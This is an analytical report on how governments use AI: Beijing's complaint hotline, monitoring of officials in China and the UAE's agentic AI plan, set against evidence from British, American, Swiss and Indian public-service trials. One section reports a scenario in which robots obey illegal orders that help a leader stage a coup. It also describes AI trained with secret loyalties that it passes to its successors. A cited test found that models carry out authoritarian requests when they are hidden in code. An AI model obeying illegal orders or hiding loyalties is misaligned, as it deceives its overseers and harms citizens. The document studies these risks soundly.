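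Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues followed one call through the system. At 10:02 one morning in November 2021, a man reported garbage outside a factory. An operator recorded the complaint using a scheme with 2,245 detailed categories and sent it to the district, which passed it to the town. The town confirmed receipt at 10:11. Its officials inspected the site the next day, and village representatives cleared the garbage. The hotline then called the man back to ask whether he was satisfied.

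Government responses used to be much slower. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) describes a woman who called repeatedly in 2017 about a blocked storm drain. For more than two weeks, a city bureau and the local government each insisted that it was the other's job. They acted only after she complained on social media.

AI's main role in the new system is to assign complaints to government offices. The software picks out keywords in a complaint and assigns it to a lead office and any departments that have to help. In June 2019, for example, it took only minutes to send a report of illegal construction in an alley to three offices, which then shared responsibility for the result. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) lists response, resolution and satisfaction rates among its criteria for evaluating this work, and poor scores can damage officials' careers.

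By the city's own figures, complaint handling improved greatly. An official told the state-owned *China Daily* that the resolution rate had risen from 53 to 97 percent since the reform (Wang 2024, *Technology-enabled hotline raises citizens' sense of happiness*). Li and colleagues report that the average time to resolve a complaint fell from more than 20 days to fewer than 5 by the end of 2022. Successful joint handling of complaints involving several agencies rose from 42 percent in 2017 to 78 percent in 2022.

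These figures come from officials who benefit when the numbers look good. Li and colleagues warn that the pressure encourages quick fixes that close a case without solving the underlying problem. Li and colleagues also had privileged access to the reform as insiders, and one of Habich-Sobiegalla's co-authors works at the Central Party School and conducted the interviews for a project that the city commissioned.

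An international comparison, *Assessment Report on the Government Service Hotlines Around the Globe* (2024), is no more independent. According to a press release on Newswit (2024), a research center at the state news agency Xinhua and an institute at Tsinghua University compiled it. The release describes the city's model as "groundbreaking".

The reform probably made the city faster, since both research teams describe its failures as well as its successes. AI's contribution is much less clear. The software arrived with rankings of local offices and strong pressure from party leaders, and Li and colleagues think the technology would have achieved little without that pressure. Beijing was also the only Chinese city, as of 2024, that ranked its neighborhoods in this way with direct consequences for officials' promotions, although Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, had begun to copy it.

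The best evidence that complaints shape policy is a program that began in 2021. The city analyzes past calls and picks common problems to solve before more people call about them. Broken and missing street lamps were among the first it chose. Official reports credit the program with more than 100 new or revised policies.

The party still decides which complaints matter. During the pandemic, speed counted for 40 percent of an office's score on COVID requests, compared with 20 percent on ordinary requests, and the caller's satisfaction counted for only 20 percent. Officials also classify some requests as "unreasonable", including objections to the demolition of illegal buildings. Most of the housing Beijing has demolished in recent years was home to migrants. Local staff have to investigate and report on these calls, but the policy stays the same.

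In the fall of 2022, people flooded the hotline with complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care. Local officials could do little about them because higher levels of government made the decisions. Sorting complaints faster does not help much when everyone is complaining about the same national policy.

Better AI would not remove this limit. Li and colleagues studied a period that ended in 2022, and Chinese local governments have since adopted language models. These models can recognize when two callers are describing the same leaking pipe in different words, and can draft the reports that take up much of local officials' time. But someone still has to repair the pipe, and a caller who objects to the demolition of her home needs a different decision.

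### Service for individuals and police for groups

Beijing's rules suggest that the two predictions may both be right, but about different complaints. Problems with water, power, gas or heating have a 24-hour deadline, and most other requests have seven days. Requests that the hotline classifies as "sudden, collective, and extreme" go straight to the police and the local party committee, who must send people to the scene and report back within two hours.

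The rule makes collective action one of the things that makes a service request a police matter. This does not prove that the police arrest anyone. A category that broad might cover a burst gas main as well as an angry crowd, and a crowd may need police protection.

The hotline also gives the city information about the callers. Operators can see whether a caller comes from a household that complains often, or belongs to a "special population", such as people with mental illness or addiction. The city's analysts look for signs of possible unrest in the same data that includes reports about street lamps.

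Xu distinguishes between a ruler's ignorance of what citizens think and citizens' ignorance of what other citizens think. A hotline also helps an autocrat because it reduces the ruler's ignorance but does little about the citizens'. Suppose 300 households in a housing complex have leaking roofs, and each calls the hotline separately. The city learns that the whole complex is defective, but each household may think its leak is an isolated case. If one resident collects 300 signatures instead, the households learn about the wider problem too.

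Web forums are more open, but officials still have some control over what people learn from them. Anyone could read the posts and replies on about 85 percent of the county forums that Chen and colleagues examined. Fewer than 5 percent of the forums displayed new posts immediately, and most displayed them only after review.

Officials sometimes accommodate groups as well as individuals, however. In the experiment with county forums, requests that hinted at collective action got more replies than requests that were merely polite. Many of the small-business protests that Freedom House recorded also met with no known repression. Officials may satisfy a group whose demand is local and easy to meet, but turn to the police when the group keeps organizing or asks for something they can't give.

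The evidence for the two predictions also concerns different kinds of spending. Repairing a street lamp costs much less than raising everyone's pension. A county could therefore answer every call promptly while its welfare budget grew more slowly than it would have without surveillance. Residents would notice the repaired lamp but would not know about a pension increase the government no longer felt it needed to offer.

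Researchers could test this by comparing welfare spending in places where the police bought a lot of facial recognition with spending in places where they bought little. The procurement records behind *AI-tocracy* would supply the data on police purchases. The spending data is harder to get, because the national yearbooks Xu used for each county's spending were available only up to the 2008 edition.

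## Watching or replacing officials with AI

Even if a government knows what its citizens want, or which of them it wants to arrest, officials still have to act on that knowledge. They may be lazy, corrupt, or sympathetic to the people they have orders to arrest. Some rulers now hope to use AI to watch their officials more closely or to replace them entirely.

### Why autocrats distrust their own officials

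The **principal-agent problem** is the difficulty a superior (the principal) has in getting a subordinate (the agent, here a person, not software) to do what the superior wants when the subordinate has different goals and knows things the superior doesn't. For example, a minister may want cleaner air while a mayor wants the tax revenue from a steel mill, and only the mayor knows how much the mill pollutes. The minister can promise to promote mayors who meet their targets, but this also gives mayors a reason to lie about the results.

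Officials in democracies may also lie to their leaders, but outsiders help catch them at no cost to the government. For example, a journalist or an opposition councillor may expose a lying mayor. An autocrat who has silenced such people must rely on inspectors, who are also his agents and may lie to him too.

Autocrats face a second difficulty, the **loyalty-competence trade-off**: they must often choose between able subordinates who could turn on them and loyal ones who govern badly. A general who can win wars could probably also organize a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that an able general has a 4 percent chance each year of overthrowing the ruler, and a mediocre one has a 1 percent chance. Over ten years, the risk is about 34 percent with the able general and 10 percent with the mediocre one. A ruler who thinks a coup would kill him may well choose the mediocre general and accept some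 lost battles. Leaders of stable democracies seldom have to think this way, because ambitious rivals can run for office and a leader who loses can retire safely.

### Two ways out of the trade-off

In October 2026, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI seems to offer autocrats two solutions to their problems with officials, which are to watch them or to replace them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) calls these monitoring and substitution.

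Monitoring means using AI to keep track of subordinates. Software can detect when a local official starts spending more or meeting different people, so the ruler doesn't have to depend on informants, who have interests of their own. If the able general expected the ruler's software to detect his plotting, his yearly chance of a successful coup might fall from 4 to 2 percent. His chance over ten years would then be 18 percent instead of 34, and the ruler might decide that a good general was worth the risk after all.

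Using AI to detect generals who are plotting a coup would work only if the software were accurate. Such generals are rare, so even software with a small error rate could flag more loyal generals than plotters. Software that searches for protest organizers has the same problem. A ruler who arrested several loyal generals by mistake would give the others a reason to plot.

Substitution means giving a subordinate's job to a machine. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors are AI-generated. She was pleased that they need no salary and that police will not search their homes. They also will not interrupt a broadcast with an antiwar sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did on Russian television soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half or slightly more of the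 country's officials.

### How Beijing got more honest pollution readings

The best test of monitoring comes from air pollution in China. In the early 2010s, the central government judged local officials partly by their pollution figures. But local environmental bureaus collected those figures and sent them to Beijing, which did not check them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number.

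The government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent their readings to Beijing and the public in real time. The deadline was January 2013 for 74 cities and January 2014 for another 116. Software raised an alert when readings from nearby stations disagreed. The instruments that measured PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) stayed the same, so new equipment could not explain any change in those readings.

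*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) studied 654 air-monitoring stations in 123 cities that had data from before and after they switched to automatic reporting. It used a regression discontinuity design, comparing each station's readings just before and just after the day it switched. The switch itself would not make the air worse, so a sudden jump in the readings would show how much pollution officials had been hiding.

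Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35 percent of the average reading after the switch, but satellite measurements of haze did not jump. Cities could switch early, and some might have chosen a time of year when cleaner air would hide the difference. But in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. Reported pollution also stayed higher over the following year.

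Officials had lied mostly about PM10, which mattered to their careers because it determined a city's official pollution score more than 90 percent of the time. Readings of nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the score, rose by only 6 percent after the switch, and readings of sulfur dioxide did not clearly change. Greenstone and colleagues could examine 74 cities individually, and found a clear jump in PM10 readings in 33 of them. The jumps tended to be larger in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

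Residents also learned from the new readings. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after the switch, although the government was also publicizing pollution more at the time.

### How local officials fought back

City bureaus still maintained the automatic air-quality stations, and some sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, took it out when the readings became suspiciously low, and put it back when pollution rose. In 2016 the environment ministry therefore handed the stations over to six private companies that it chose and paid directly.

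*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that city governments responded to pollution monitoring by giving other business to the companies that ran the monitors. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to its monitoring company rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted, and so could benefit from good pollution figures.

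After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell but the satellite readings stayed the same. The city also took less action against polluting businesses within 15 kilometers of a station, presumably because it no longer needed cleaner air to report lower pollution. By a rough calculation, these contracts undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them.

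The pollution monitors relied on sensors and internet connections much more than on AI, but they show that automatic monitoring can make lying much harder, and that officials can undermine it by finding new people to influence. Pollution is also unusually easy to monitor, because a satellite can provide an independent check. A ruler has no comparable way to check whether a police chief would support him in a crisis.

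### An anti-corruption system that officials resisted

China has also used AI to watch officials more directly. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies built a system, nicknamed "Zero Trust", to find corruption among government workers. The journalist Stephen Chen reported in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* that it had helped catch 8,721 officials, although only 30 counties and cities used it.

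Chen describes a system that could compare records from more than 150 protected government databases and map an official's social relationships in several layers. The map could help investigators notice, for example, that a contract had gone to a company owned by the official's brother-in-law, even if neither man's records looked unusual.

According to Gunitsky, local governments began to scale the system back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. He thinks it probably worked too well for them to tolerate. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of officials caught how often the software was wrong or how many corrupt officials it missed. Honest officials would also have objected to a system that searched their private lives and sometimes accused them falsely.

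In either case, the central government depended on local officials to operate a system that threatened them. It could not easily punish them all for resisting, because it also needed them to run schools, collect taxes and police the streets. A ruler who learns that most of his officials are corrupt may still have to keep most of them.

China kept pursuing the idea. In January 2025 Xi Jinping called for better tools against corruption, and new guidelines followed for using AI to detect rigged bidding on public contracts. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes an official in Zhejiang province whom investigators detained that month after AI flagged several tenders. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders. Kam's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025) describes the use of DeepSeek's models in the wider campaign. Checking tenders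 may provoke less resistance than searching through every official's finances and friendships, because it threatens fewer people.

Beijing may also have learned to leave local governments less control over the software. Its guidelines for using large AI models in government, translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, urge lower-level offices to use the same systems as their superiors. This advice is part of a warning against careless adoption, but a county would also find a shared system harder to switch off.

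Nagawa (2026) warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that illiberal leaders in democracies, like established autocrats, could use AI monitoring to find civil servants who resist abuses of power.

### The Emirates' plan to hand work to AI agents

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies, plans to go beyond monitoring officials. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced on April 23, 2026 that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making". The agents are supposed to carry out routine tasks, analyze data and make decisions with little human involvement.

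Most of the work announced since then has been preparation. In May the Cabinet set out each ministry's responsibilities and launched a training program, the Dubai Media Office reported. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that began the project's strategy and policy work. The news agency ANI's report, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), quotes the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", which sounds more cautious than April's promise of autonomous decisions.

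In November the UAE Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which ministries can build and run their own AI agents. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the first 17 partners. Nine technology companies will also help train more than 80,000 government employees, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). A separate program in Dubai, one of the seven emirates, will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies (*Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*, The National, 2026).

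None of these steps shows how much work agents have taken over from officials, and the 50 percent target will be hard to check. If an agent drafts a permit and an official reads and signs it, a ministry could count the permit as transformed even though a person still made the decision. The government will assess ministries on how quickly they adopt AI (News On AIR, *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years*, 2026), so they will have a reason to count generously. China's mayors had a similar incentive when they reported their own pollution.

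The deadline is also unclear. In late November, seven months after the first announcement, *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) still described the goal as two years away.

Even if the plan succeeds, it may do little to change whom the country's rulers have to trust. Routine work such as renewing licenses is the easiest to automate, and the clerks who do it are in no position to stage a coup. Replacing a thousand of them with an AI agent could make the government cheaper and faster without affecting the generals' loyalty. The plan is therefore a better test of whether AI agents can improve public services than of whether a ruler can escape the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

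### If nobody is left to refuse

The most worrying version of substitution concerns soldiers and police. Amodei argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Truex quotes, that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". AI-enabled autocracies would have no such limits. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, develops a similar argument about leaders who want to seize power. The combined argument has four premises:

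1. Rulers need people to carry out repression.
2. Some of these people will refuse extreme orders, so rulers have to hold back.
3. AI systems and robots will become able to do these people's jobs.
4. Rulers will be able to make the machines obey them alone, and will put them into service.

If all four are true, the fear of refusal will stop restraining rulers.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the historical evidence for the second is mixed. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. But in January 2026 Iran's security forces killed enormous numbers of protesters. Human conscience sometimes protects people from their government, but rulers can select and train enforcers who are unlikely to refuse orders.

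The third premise goes well beyond what AI could do when Forethought published its report. It assumes systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning strategy, designing weapons and attacking computer networks, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1, but low running costs are of little use to a ruler until the robots can do a soldier's job.

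Repression could become easier well before AI replaces every official. Suppose an order to shoot demonstrators must pass through ten officers, each with a 5 percent chance of blocking it. If they decide independently, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one blocks it. If obedient software replaces nine of them, the chance falls to 5 percent.

The fourth premise is the most uncertain. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, because many people will want them to follow the law. It worries about cases in which developers don't settle how loyal the systems should be. In one of its scenarios, a country in a tense standoff with a rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders that could help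 the head of state stage a coup.

Developers could train AI to refuse authoritarian orders, as a good officer would. But current refusals can be easy to get around. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, a test of whether leading models resist authoritarian requests, some models refused when the tester asked directly, but all of them complied when he hid the request in code.

This argument applies to democracies too. A popular president could demand that AI systems throughout the executive branch put his instructions first, and if outraged officials resigned, they might only speed up their own replacement. An autocrat would face less opposition to buying loyal AI systems, but a democracy has more to lose from them, because officials who insist on the law help keep it a democracy. Forethought adds that once a leader had seized power, he could replace even his own supporters, and that strikes might not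 work against him if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

### Who would make the arrests

Most of these possibilities have not happened yet, and autocrats who adopt AI today still need human enforcers. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian 2026) argues that AI can show a regime what people are doing but cannot make them stop. The "last mile" is the step from detection to enforcement, and the people who carry it out can shirk, disobey or change sides.

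Better detection could increase a ruler's need for officials. If software finds 10,000 suspects where the police used to know of 150, somebody has to visit, question or detain the extra people. An officer who was willing to arrest a few known activists may become less willing when the list includes his neighbors.

But some punishments need hardly any enforcers. When officials in Henan turned bank depositors' health codes red, many of the depositors couldn't travel, and no one had to arrest them. A government can also freeze a bank account or cancel a train ticket from a computer. AI agents could make such punishments easier to use on a large scale, since they could choose the targets, issue the orders and handle complaints.

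Software may also reduce the number of people a police force needs. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police hired fewer people after buying facial recognition, which suggests such a reduction but doesn't show that the police could do without officers on the street.

Lian's objection would therefore weaken as AI improved, especially if robots and armed drones could replace police in controlling crowds. Until then, a ruler could automate most of the police force's paperwork and still lose power if the officers guarding his palace left their posts.

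### Who would control the machines

Gunitsky and Schneier mainly object that a ruler who gets rid of his officials will still depend on the engineers who run his AI. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guards, who sometimes chose new emperors. Engineers can decide which threats the software flags and how it presents them. If a rival offered them a deal during a mutiny, they could delay an alert by a few hours or let a camera feed fail. The ruler would probably not understand their work well enough to notice.

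Gunitsky cites Russia's treatment of its technology workers as evidence that rulers already depend on such people. When many of them fled after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered deferments from conscription, subsidized their mortgages, and exempted their companies from taxes. When Putin ordered a mobilization seven months later, technology workers received waivers. These concessions show that the regime badly wanted to keep its engineers, but they are weaker evidence that it feared betrayal, since a country at war also needs engineers for its banks and phone networks.

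The pollution monitors offer more direct evidence. The few companies that ran them were technically skilled and hard for Beijing to check, and city governments managed to influence them. But the cities only wanted lower pollution figures, and a company willing to help with that might not risk helping with a coup.

Depending on fewer people also has advantages for a ruler. He can pay a hundred engineers very well and have them watched closely, which he could not do with a hundred thousand officers. Several teams could check one another's work. But each engineer can do much more damage than an ordinary officer, so trusting the wrong one may be fatal.

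Rulers would depend less on engineers if AI systems could maintain and retrain themselves. Gunitsky doubts that this will happen in the foreseeable future, though a prominent AI researcher he spoke to expects it soon. But a ruler without engineers would have to trust systems he could not inspect. Forethought warns that AI could have secret loyalties, trained by its builders to serve them while appearing to serve someone else. If such a system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. One hidden instruction could then affect a whole army of machines, whereas a plotter in a human army has to win over officers one by one.

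Many autocrats would also depend on foreigners, because few countries can build the most advanced AI. OpenAI and Oracle, which are subject to American law, will operate the giant data center that is the UAE's flagship AI project. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. A ministry that relied on those models would have needed a replacement immediately.

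Some rulers may prefer to get AI from foreign suppliers than from their own engineers. Byzantine emperors hired the Varangian Guard from abroad, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion that could put down revolts, according to Gunitsky. Foreign guards have few local allies and little chance of taking the throne. The same is true of a foreign AI company, but it also answers to a government that may one day want concessions from the ruler.

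Progress in AI could increase or reduce this dependence. If the best systems require ever more computing power, fewer countries will be able to build them, and the rest will have to rent them. But a ruler may not need the best system. A government can download a model whose developer has published its weights and run it on its own computers, where nobody abroad can switch it off. The government would still need chips, and people able to check that the model had no hidden loyalties.

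## What AI has delivered in democratic public services

Democratic governments have mostly used AI to help officials do their existing work, not to replace them. If this makes public services faster or more accurate, democracies could benefit as much from better services as autocracies do from greater control. Democracies also publish evaluations of their AI projects, including some with disappointing results, so we can check how much the public has benefited so far.

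### From saved minutes to public benefit

An AI tool usually benefits the public in several steps. It saves officials time, they use the time to complete more tasks, the office decides more cases correctly, and more citizens get what they are entitled to. Those citizens may then trust the government more. A gain at one step may not lead to a gain at the next.

Imagine a benefits office with 100 caseworkers who each decide six cases a day and get 90 percent of them right. A new AI tool saves each of them 30 minutes a day. If a case takes 75 minutes, they could decide 40 more cases between them. But half of the saved time goes to meetings and email, so they decide only 20 more. They also overlook some of the tool's mistakes, and their accuracy falls to 87 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

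| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided per day | 600 | 620 |
| Decided correctly | 540 | 539 |
| Decided wrongly | 60 | 81 |

The caseworkers can truthfully report that the tool saves them half an hour a day, but the office makes slightly fewer correct decisions than before, and 21 more people a day get a wrong decision.

A small time saving can also have a large effect at a bottleneck. Suppose one clerk answers a phone line that gets an average of nine calls an hour, at random times, and the average call takes six minutes. In a standard queueing model, callers wait 54 minutes on average. If AI makes calls 10 percent shorter, the average wait falls to 23 minutes, because the clerk had barely been keeping up. Saving this clerk a few minutes would help the public more than saving an hour for an official whose work nobody is waiting for. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which models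 access to American food benefits as a queue, includes AI as something that might shorten calls or let people serve themselves.

### Minutes saved in the British civil service

For the last three months of 2024, the largest British trial gave 20,000 government employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Eighty-two percent did not want to go back to working without it.

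The average is a rough estimate. Users chose from ranges that went up to "more than an hour", and the researchers used the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. They had no comparison group, and only 7,115 people answered the survey. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would have been about 9 minutes. That figure is probably too low, since around 80 percent of license holders used Copilot at least once a month.

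The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examined the department's own 1,000 licenses more closely. Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted time as lost rather than saved if nobody used what Copilot produced or if the person did the task only because Copilot was available. The table shows the average hours saved per task.

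| Task | As reported | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarizing research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment makes sense because someone who spends half an hour creating an image her department never needed has lost that half hour, even if she thinks she saved an hour and a half. The adjusted figures still depend on people's guesses, and only 32 percent of license holders returned a diary.

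The evaluators also watched people do the same tasks with and without Copilot. Those with Copilot took about 13 minutes to summarize reports, compared with 42 minutes for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. But they analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Only 11 people took part, and AI tools have become much better at data analysis since 2024.

The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had made it more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. Measuring productivity was not one of the evaluation's main aims, so these findings do not show that it stayed the same. Interviews suggest that people spent some of the saved time on policy work, training sessions or lunchtime walks.

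The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 colleagues without a license, and adjusted for differences in their jobs and their enthusiasm for AI. Copilot users saved an estimated 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is better evidence than the 26-minute figure, but the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and everyone still estimated their own time. The department gave licenses only to central office staff, so the results don't show whether AI would help Jobcentre staff deal with claimants faster.

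Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports that software developers in the British government saved 56 minutes a day by using AI coding assistants, though the trial's evaluators warned that optimistic developers may have overestimated the saving.

### When staff adopt AI before their employers do

Many public employees started using AI before their employers had a plan for it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in March 2025. The table shows what percentage had used generative AI (such as ChatGPT) at work and what percentage said their organization had adopted AI.

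| Region | Used generative AI | Organization had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84 | just over 50 |
| United States | 70 | 32 |
| European Union (seven countries) | 65 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 55 | 36 |

About four in five users said AI made them more productive, but only 29 percent said it had increased what their employers expected of them. This may explain why the gains are hard to find in an office's results. A manager who doesn't know that an official finishes her reports an hour early won't know to give her more cases. Users also relied on AI mainly for email and documents, and least for working directly with the public.

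The respondents came from an online platform whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology, so the survey probably overstates how many public employees use AI. That bias should have less effect on the gap between employees and their organizations.

Officials may also need training that fits their own work. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes an internal control office in the health department of Brazil's Federal District, where staff were not using free AI tools available in a browser. The office reported productivity gains in 2024 after its staff took a course in a structured method for using AI. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the gains came from the course.

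### Whether AI makes officials' answers more accurate

People applying for benefits may care more about getting correct advice than about saving officials time. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested whether a chatbot could help caseworkers give correct advice. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps, and gave each of them 45 difficult questions about the rules. Randomly chosen caseworkers also saw a chatbot's suggested answers, which the researchers had written in advance to control how often the chatbot was right.

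Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Those with a chatbot that was right 53 to 73 percent of the time answered 57 percent correctly, and those with one that was right at least 96 percent of the time answered 76 percent correctly.

On easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right on their own, a wrong chatbot suggestion reduced their accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 percent correctly, compared with 22 percent for those without suggestions.

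Many governments count on human review to catch AI's mistakes. In this experiment, reviewers let many mistakes through and also rejected many correct answers. More accurate AI would reduce the number of mistakes that get through, but it would not keep caseworkers from rejecting correct answers unless they learned when to trust it.

The experiment used invented clients, and Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe caseworkers' use of a real chatbot in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. Nava, the company that built it, ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of those with access used the chatbot, and they asked it 14 questions each on average, or about one a week. At that rate, even a very accurate chatbot can't help many clients. Use declined during the pilot,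 and the effect on caseworkers' workload was inconclusive.

### A Swiss trial that raised employment

The strongest evidence that government AI has benefited the public comes from a randomized trial in Switzerland, where the government assigns refugees to cantons under quotas. A program called GeoMatch uses past records to predict how likely each refugee is to find work in each canton, then looks for the assignments that would produce the most employment overall.

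For example, suppose refugee A has a 40 percent chance of finding work in Geneva and a 30 percent chance in Zurich, while refugee B has a 20 percent chance in Geneva and a 30 percent chance in Zurich. Each canton has one place. Sending A to Geneva and B to Zurich gives an expected 0.7 jobs, and the reverse gives only 0.5. Neither canton takes more refugees than before, but more of them find work. (These chances are invented.)

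*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers about 2,000 cases, each a single refugee or a family, between January 2020 and June 2023. The Swiss migration authority randomly assigned each case a recommendation from GeoMatch or one that imitated the usual procedure. Placement officers made the final decision without knowing where the recommendation came from.

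Adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3 percent of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 4.3 points. The effect grew with time. After three years, someone was working in 47.7 percent of comparison households, and GeoMatch raised that share by 5.2 points, or about 50 households per thousand.

GeoMatch had no clear effect on refugees who arrived in 2020 and 2021. It was trained on records from before the pandemic, which were probably a poor guide to who would find work during it. The effect was larger for those who arrived in 2022 and 2023, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

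GeoMatch saved officials little or no time but improved the decision itself, so the public benefit did not depend on how officials used any time saved. It was also compared with a weak alternative, since the recommendations that imitated the usual procedure chose a canton at random within the quotas. Software may have more trouble improving on the decisions of an experienced official who knows the applicant. But the Swiss records did not include refugees' education, work experience or language skills, so a program with better data might do more.

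### How an Indian state modernized payments in two years

An older trial shows that a democracy can also improve services quickly on a very large scale. Between 2010 and 2012, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced "Smartcards", which used biometric data such as fingerprints to confirm who was collecting a welfare payment. Fingerprint matching is much simpler than today's AI, but it helped make sure that money reached the right person, which governments now also use AI to do.

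The payments came from pensions and from a program that guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Officials had been stealing some of the money. For instance, an official could record ten days of work for a woman who had done none, and keep the wages. This became harder once she had to identify herself in person to collect the money.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, worked with the state to randomize the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, got the cards. In subdistricts that got them early:

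- Workers collected their wages 6 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment.
- Households earned 24 percent more from the work program, although the government spent no more on it.
- The share of the work program's money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, or about two-fifths.
- The share of households who had worked in the program rose by 7 points from 42 percent, apparently because officials now had to provide real work for the wages they claimed.

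For the work program, the new system cost about $4 million and reduced theft by an estimated $38.5 million a year. About nine in ten recipients who had used it preferred it to the old one.

The biometric technology was responsible for only part of this. The state had also paid banks to hire local staff who brought cash to the villages. In villages that switched to this system, payments became faster even for people without a card, but theft fell only among people who had one. This comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that better organization sped up payments and the fingerprint checks reduced fraud.

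After two years, the new system handled about half of the payments in these subdistricts. The United States took more than 15 years to convert all Social Security payments to electronic transfers. But VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* points out that Andhra Pradesh had a more capable administration than many Indian states and strong political support for the project. The same three economists later studied biometric checks on food rations in the state of Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and some poor households lost benefits because they had not linked an identity number to their ration card.

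### What slows democracies down

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed leaders in 120 public organizations for its *State of digital government review* (2025). It estimated that fully digitizing public services could save more than £45 billion a year, but found that nearly half of central government services still had no digital option.

Old computer systems are a large part of the problem. They made up an estimated 28 percent of systems in central departments in 2024, up from 26 percent the year before. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) found that every front-line police force still used a criminal records database introduced in 1974. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then have to retype the information into several old systems. They would still have to do this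 even if an AI tool checked applications instantly. Think Digital Partners' *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul* (2026) reports a think tank's warning that such systems keep many public bodies from adopting AI.

The government's data is also scattered. Only 27 percent of the leaders surveyed thought their data gave them a full picture of what their organization was doing. Someone who moves house has to contact ten organizations. A Swiss-style program would be hard to build with such scattered data, because it has to link officials' decisions to what happened to people afterward.

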